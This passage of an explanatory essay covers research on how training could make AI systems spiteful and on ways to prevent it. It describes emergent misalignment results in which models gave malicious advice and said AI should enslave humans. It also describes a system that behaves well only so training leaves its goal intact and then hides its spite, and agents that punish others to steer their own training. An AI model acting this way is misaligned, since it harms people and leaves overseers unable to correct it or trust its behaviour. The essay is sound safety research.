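Another difficulty is that these models usually assume players work out their best action from their preferences. In Chicken, a player known to insist out of habit does just as well as a spiteful one, with less thought. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines what happens if complicated strategies put players at a disadvantage. In a single game, selection then favours a simple fixed action. But across many games, preferences can become stable again, because a player can apply the same spite weight in all of them but would need a separate habit for each.

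By this reasoning, an AI system trained on one bargaining game might learn to insist on its demands only in that game. A system trained on a hundred different games is more likely to acquire something like a general preference, which it could carry into situations its developers never tried.

### Four routes to a spiteful AI

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could make an AI system spiteful. The table pairs each with the changes to training that address it most directly.

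| How spite could arise | Example | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Spite makes other agents give way | Training on many games like Chicken | Remove such games |
| Hurting others raises the score directly | Keeping only the highest scorer in a group | Select on absolute scores, reward agents for benefiting others, or replace zero-sum games |
| The system copies human spite, or infers that people want it | Learning from someone who retaliates even when it doesn't help them | Instruct the people who give demonstrations, and filter the data |
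| The system generalises badly | A useful habit of deterrence turns into a wish for revenge | Search for situations that provoke spite, and penalise it there |

Switching to absolute scores helps only in games where both sides can gain. In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever raises one side's score lowers the other's by the same amount, so wanting the opponent to do badly works as well as wanting to score points. Macé and colleagues think training on many such games could therefore make a system spiteful, and suggest replacing them with tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception for debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other, because the method depends on the contest.

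If developers reward agents for benefiting others, the effect depends on the size of the reward and the number of agents. With two agents and relative scoring, a bonus equal to half of the rival's payoff reduces the spite weight from 1 to 0.5. With ten agents, a bonus of 1/9 of each rival's payoff removes the spite, and a larger one makes the agent altruistic towards its rivals. Such rewards may also have side effects. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to be cooperative made them more punitive.

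Relative scoring is already common in language model training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. This is normally harmless because the attempts can't affect one another. If developers put them in a shared environment, the formula for relative selection would apply. In a group of eight, training would reinforce giving up 1 point to lower another attempt's score by more than 7.

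Training can also produce agents that punish excessively, because it doesn't correct threats that are never carried out. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish any betrayal for ever. Neither betrays the other during training, so neither carries out the threat, but a misunderstanding after training could set it off. Macé and colleagues add that a system may learn a simple wish to hurt cheats more easily than it learns which punishments are useful.

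They suspect that something similar happened to people, whose taste for revenge probably began as deterrence but often goes much further. One of their examples is the belief that sinners deserve eternal torment, which would have been hard to predict from the evolutionary benefits of revenge. Developers therefore can't rely only on removing the known causes of spite and should also look for spite that arises unexpectedly.

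Later experiments support this concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists several in which a model became malicious after training that had little to do with malice. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models, particularly GPT-4o, then gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in areas like music and architecture, and it then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time. Neither set of training examples contained spite, so filtering them for it would have removed nothing.

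### Keeping the ability to deter

An AI system that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit. Suppose a cheat takes 10 from an agent, which can then give up 5 to make the cheat lose 20. If the two will meet again and one punishment is enough to stop the cheating, punishing saves the agent 10 next time, which is more than the 5 it gives up. A vengeful agent with a spite weight above 0.25 would punish the cheat even if they were never going to meet again.

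Giving the agent another option can help tell these motives apart, as the blue button did in the experiments on first strikes. Suppose the agent could instead give up 3 to make the cheat lose 12. Cheating gains only 10, so this milder punishment is enough to deter it, and an agent that only wants to deter will choose the milder punishment. An agent with a spite weight above 0.25 will prefer the harsher one, because giving up 2 more makes the cheat lose another 8. The test is less clear when the agent isn't sure how much punishment will be enough, since a cautious agent might then choose the harsher punishment too.

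Macé and colleagues say that developers might in principle want AI systems to punish every cheat, even when the punishment comes too late to deter that cheat, but that this may be difficult to train. They suggest automatically testing explanations for a system's punishments and using alignment tools to examine the reasoning behind them. They also want evidence that measures against spite don't make a system much less capable, since developers would otherwise be reluctant to adopt them.

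Training might also shape the motive without changing the behaviour. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), a later post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues point out that rewards in training depend on what a model does and only loosely constrain its reasons for doing it. They think developers may be able to influence those reasons while the model still earns high rewards. If so, developers might be able to train a system to punish cheats as a deterrent rather than out of spite, with no loss of performance.

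### Would a less spiteful system get worse deals?

Other agents may make lower offers to an AI system once they see that it isn't spiteful. Macé and colleagues consider this the main way their proposal could backfire, but still think the proposal is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

They expect other agents to react only weakly, because those agents may not know what determined the system's preferences or may already have committed to a demand. And if the proposal matters mostly when alignment fails, the system that gets the worse deal will often have goals that people don't share, so people lose little.

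The lawsuit example supports the proposal to train AI systems without spite, at least for a single system whose lack of spite others don't notice. A spiteful system that refuses an offer of 30 gets no more than 30 in court, so without spite it would do at least as well and avoid a trial.

However, the same example shows a risk that Macé and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose many developers reduce spite at once. A self-interested proposer makes the generous offer of 43.3 only if it thinks more than a third of systems are spiteful. If that share falls below a third and proposers notice, they will switch to the low offer, which the remaining spiteful systems will refuse.

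| Share of systems that are spiteful | Risk of a trial before | Risk after, if proposers notice | Risk after, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 60% to 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Falls from 30% to 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Reducing spite can therefore make conflict more common, but only if spite was already widespread and the reduction is incomplete. If spiteful systems are as rare as people who pay to destroy a stranger's money, any reduction makes conflict less common.

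If other agents can see an AI system's preferences, selection can favour spite as a commitment, which makes the proposal more necessary, but a less spiteful system will also get worse deals. Neither happens if other agents can't see those preferences. Macé and colleagues worry about spite as a commitment but expect other agents to react weakly. These views can be consistent, because agents that train together for millions of rounds could learn one another's preferences well, while strangers who meet a system after its release may know very little about it.

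### Whether early training lasts

The proposal also requires that developers can influence what a system wants even when they fail to give it the goals they intended. Macé and colleagues consider what this would take under two views of how training works, both taken from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

On one view, training is highly path-dependent, so what a system learns early affects its final goals. It starts with a loose collection of motives that help it score well, one of which might be to hurt agents that get in its way. At some point these motives combine into a fairly coherent goal. By then the system understands how training works, and it may behave well only to keep training from changing that goal. A penalty for spite would have to come before that point, because afterwards it might only teach the system to hide its spite.

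For early measures to work in this case, developers must be able to predict which motives a given kind of training produces, and whether those motives will lead to a spiteful goal. Hunter and colleagues' experiments give some hope for the first prediction, since the side effects of training one model predicted those of training another fairly well. But the experiments tested models' answers to questions, which may reveal little about the final goals of a much more capable system. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, has argued that nobody can foresee how early motives will combine into a coherent goal. Macé and colleagues think that researchers haven't studied this enough to draw strong conclusions.

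On the other view, the order of training hardly matters. A system ends up with whatever motives score well and are easiest to learn. Developers could then reduce spite by choosing a scoring rule that doesn't reward hurting others, even if the rule is badly wrong in other ways. This works only if the system's goal becomes roughly what the rule rewards and stays that way in new situations. It fails if systems more naturally learn some unrelated goal and score well only to avoid correction.

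Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, or training through rewards. Developers could use it to check whether relative scoring makes models more spiteful, and by how much.

### Spite or malevolence in general

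Spite is a convenient target for intervention because theory links it to particular kinds of training, but it may arise alongside other traits. In a survey of 1,261 people, Moshagen and colleagues (2018) found that spitefulness correlates strongly with psychopathy (0.74), sadism (0.59) and Machiavellianism (0.59). If these traits also occur together in AI systems, measures against any of them could help reduce the others, and signs of one would be a reason to test for the rest.

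Language models don't seem to follow the human pattern closely, though. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, training on narcissism barely affected spitefulness, so developers might prevent very little spite by targeting narcissism.

A broader target would also cover wishes that the games with money don't measure. *What is malevolence?* reports that over 16 per cent of more than 37,000 people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too, which is somewhat more than the share who pay to destroy a stranger's money in one-off games. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and they may have had a particular enemy in mind. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds ideological fanaticism. Most fanatical ideologies demonise outsiders and forbid criticism and doubt, so fanatics may be unusually hard to persuade to give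 up their hostility.

A spiteful agent wants to frustrate someone's preferences, whether or not that person suffers, while a sadistic agent wants the person to suffer. Visible spite can protect an agent from exploitation in bargaining, and an AI system trained without it may lose that protection. Sadism is safer to remove, because it is harder to think of a situation where people would want an AI system to enjoy others' suffering.

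### From spite to malevolent AI

After publishing the 2023 proposal, the Center on Long-Term Risk turned first to measurement. Taylor's 2024 agenda aimed to identify properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to catastrophic conflict, and to look for them in existing models. The centre then became more interested in personas, the characters that language models take on, including malicious ones. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* lists advancing this work as the main goal of its experimental research for 2026.

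One result of this shift is a training method that could replace some of the filtering in the 2023 proposal. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction to always speak Spanish, the model answered in capitals but still in English. A developer could perhaps use the same method to train a negotiator on examples from skilled but vindictive people instead of discarding those examples.

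Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that, even with this method, prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the trait. For example, a negotiator might become vindictive if its client told it to be ruthless. They reduced the problem by also training on clearly safe examples without the instruction. Making 5 per cent of the examples of this kind was enough, if training repeated them until they made up a quarter of the total.

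By late 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had marked the measurement agenda and the persona agenda as superseded. Its current experimental agenda, *Preventing Malevolent AI*, concerns AI systems that would deliberately create suffering if they had the opportunity. One post in this area describes "social sanction gaming", a risk in training several agents together. Agents could influence which behaviour the training reinforces by helping agents whose behaviour they like and hurting those whose behaviour they dislike. An agent could then have a practical reason to punish others during training, even if the developers had removed every game that rewards spite.

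The new target leaves out some of the spite that narrows the bargaining range. A system that only wanted its rivals to have less would not count as malevolent under the new agenda, but it could still turn down a settlement. The centre's other main line of work, on safe Pareto improvements, deals with failed bargaining more directly, but the benefits those methods guarantee shrink as both sides become more spiteful.
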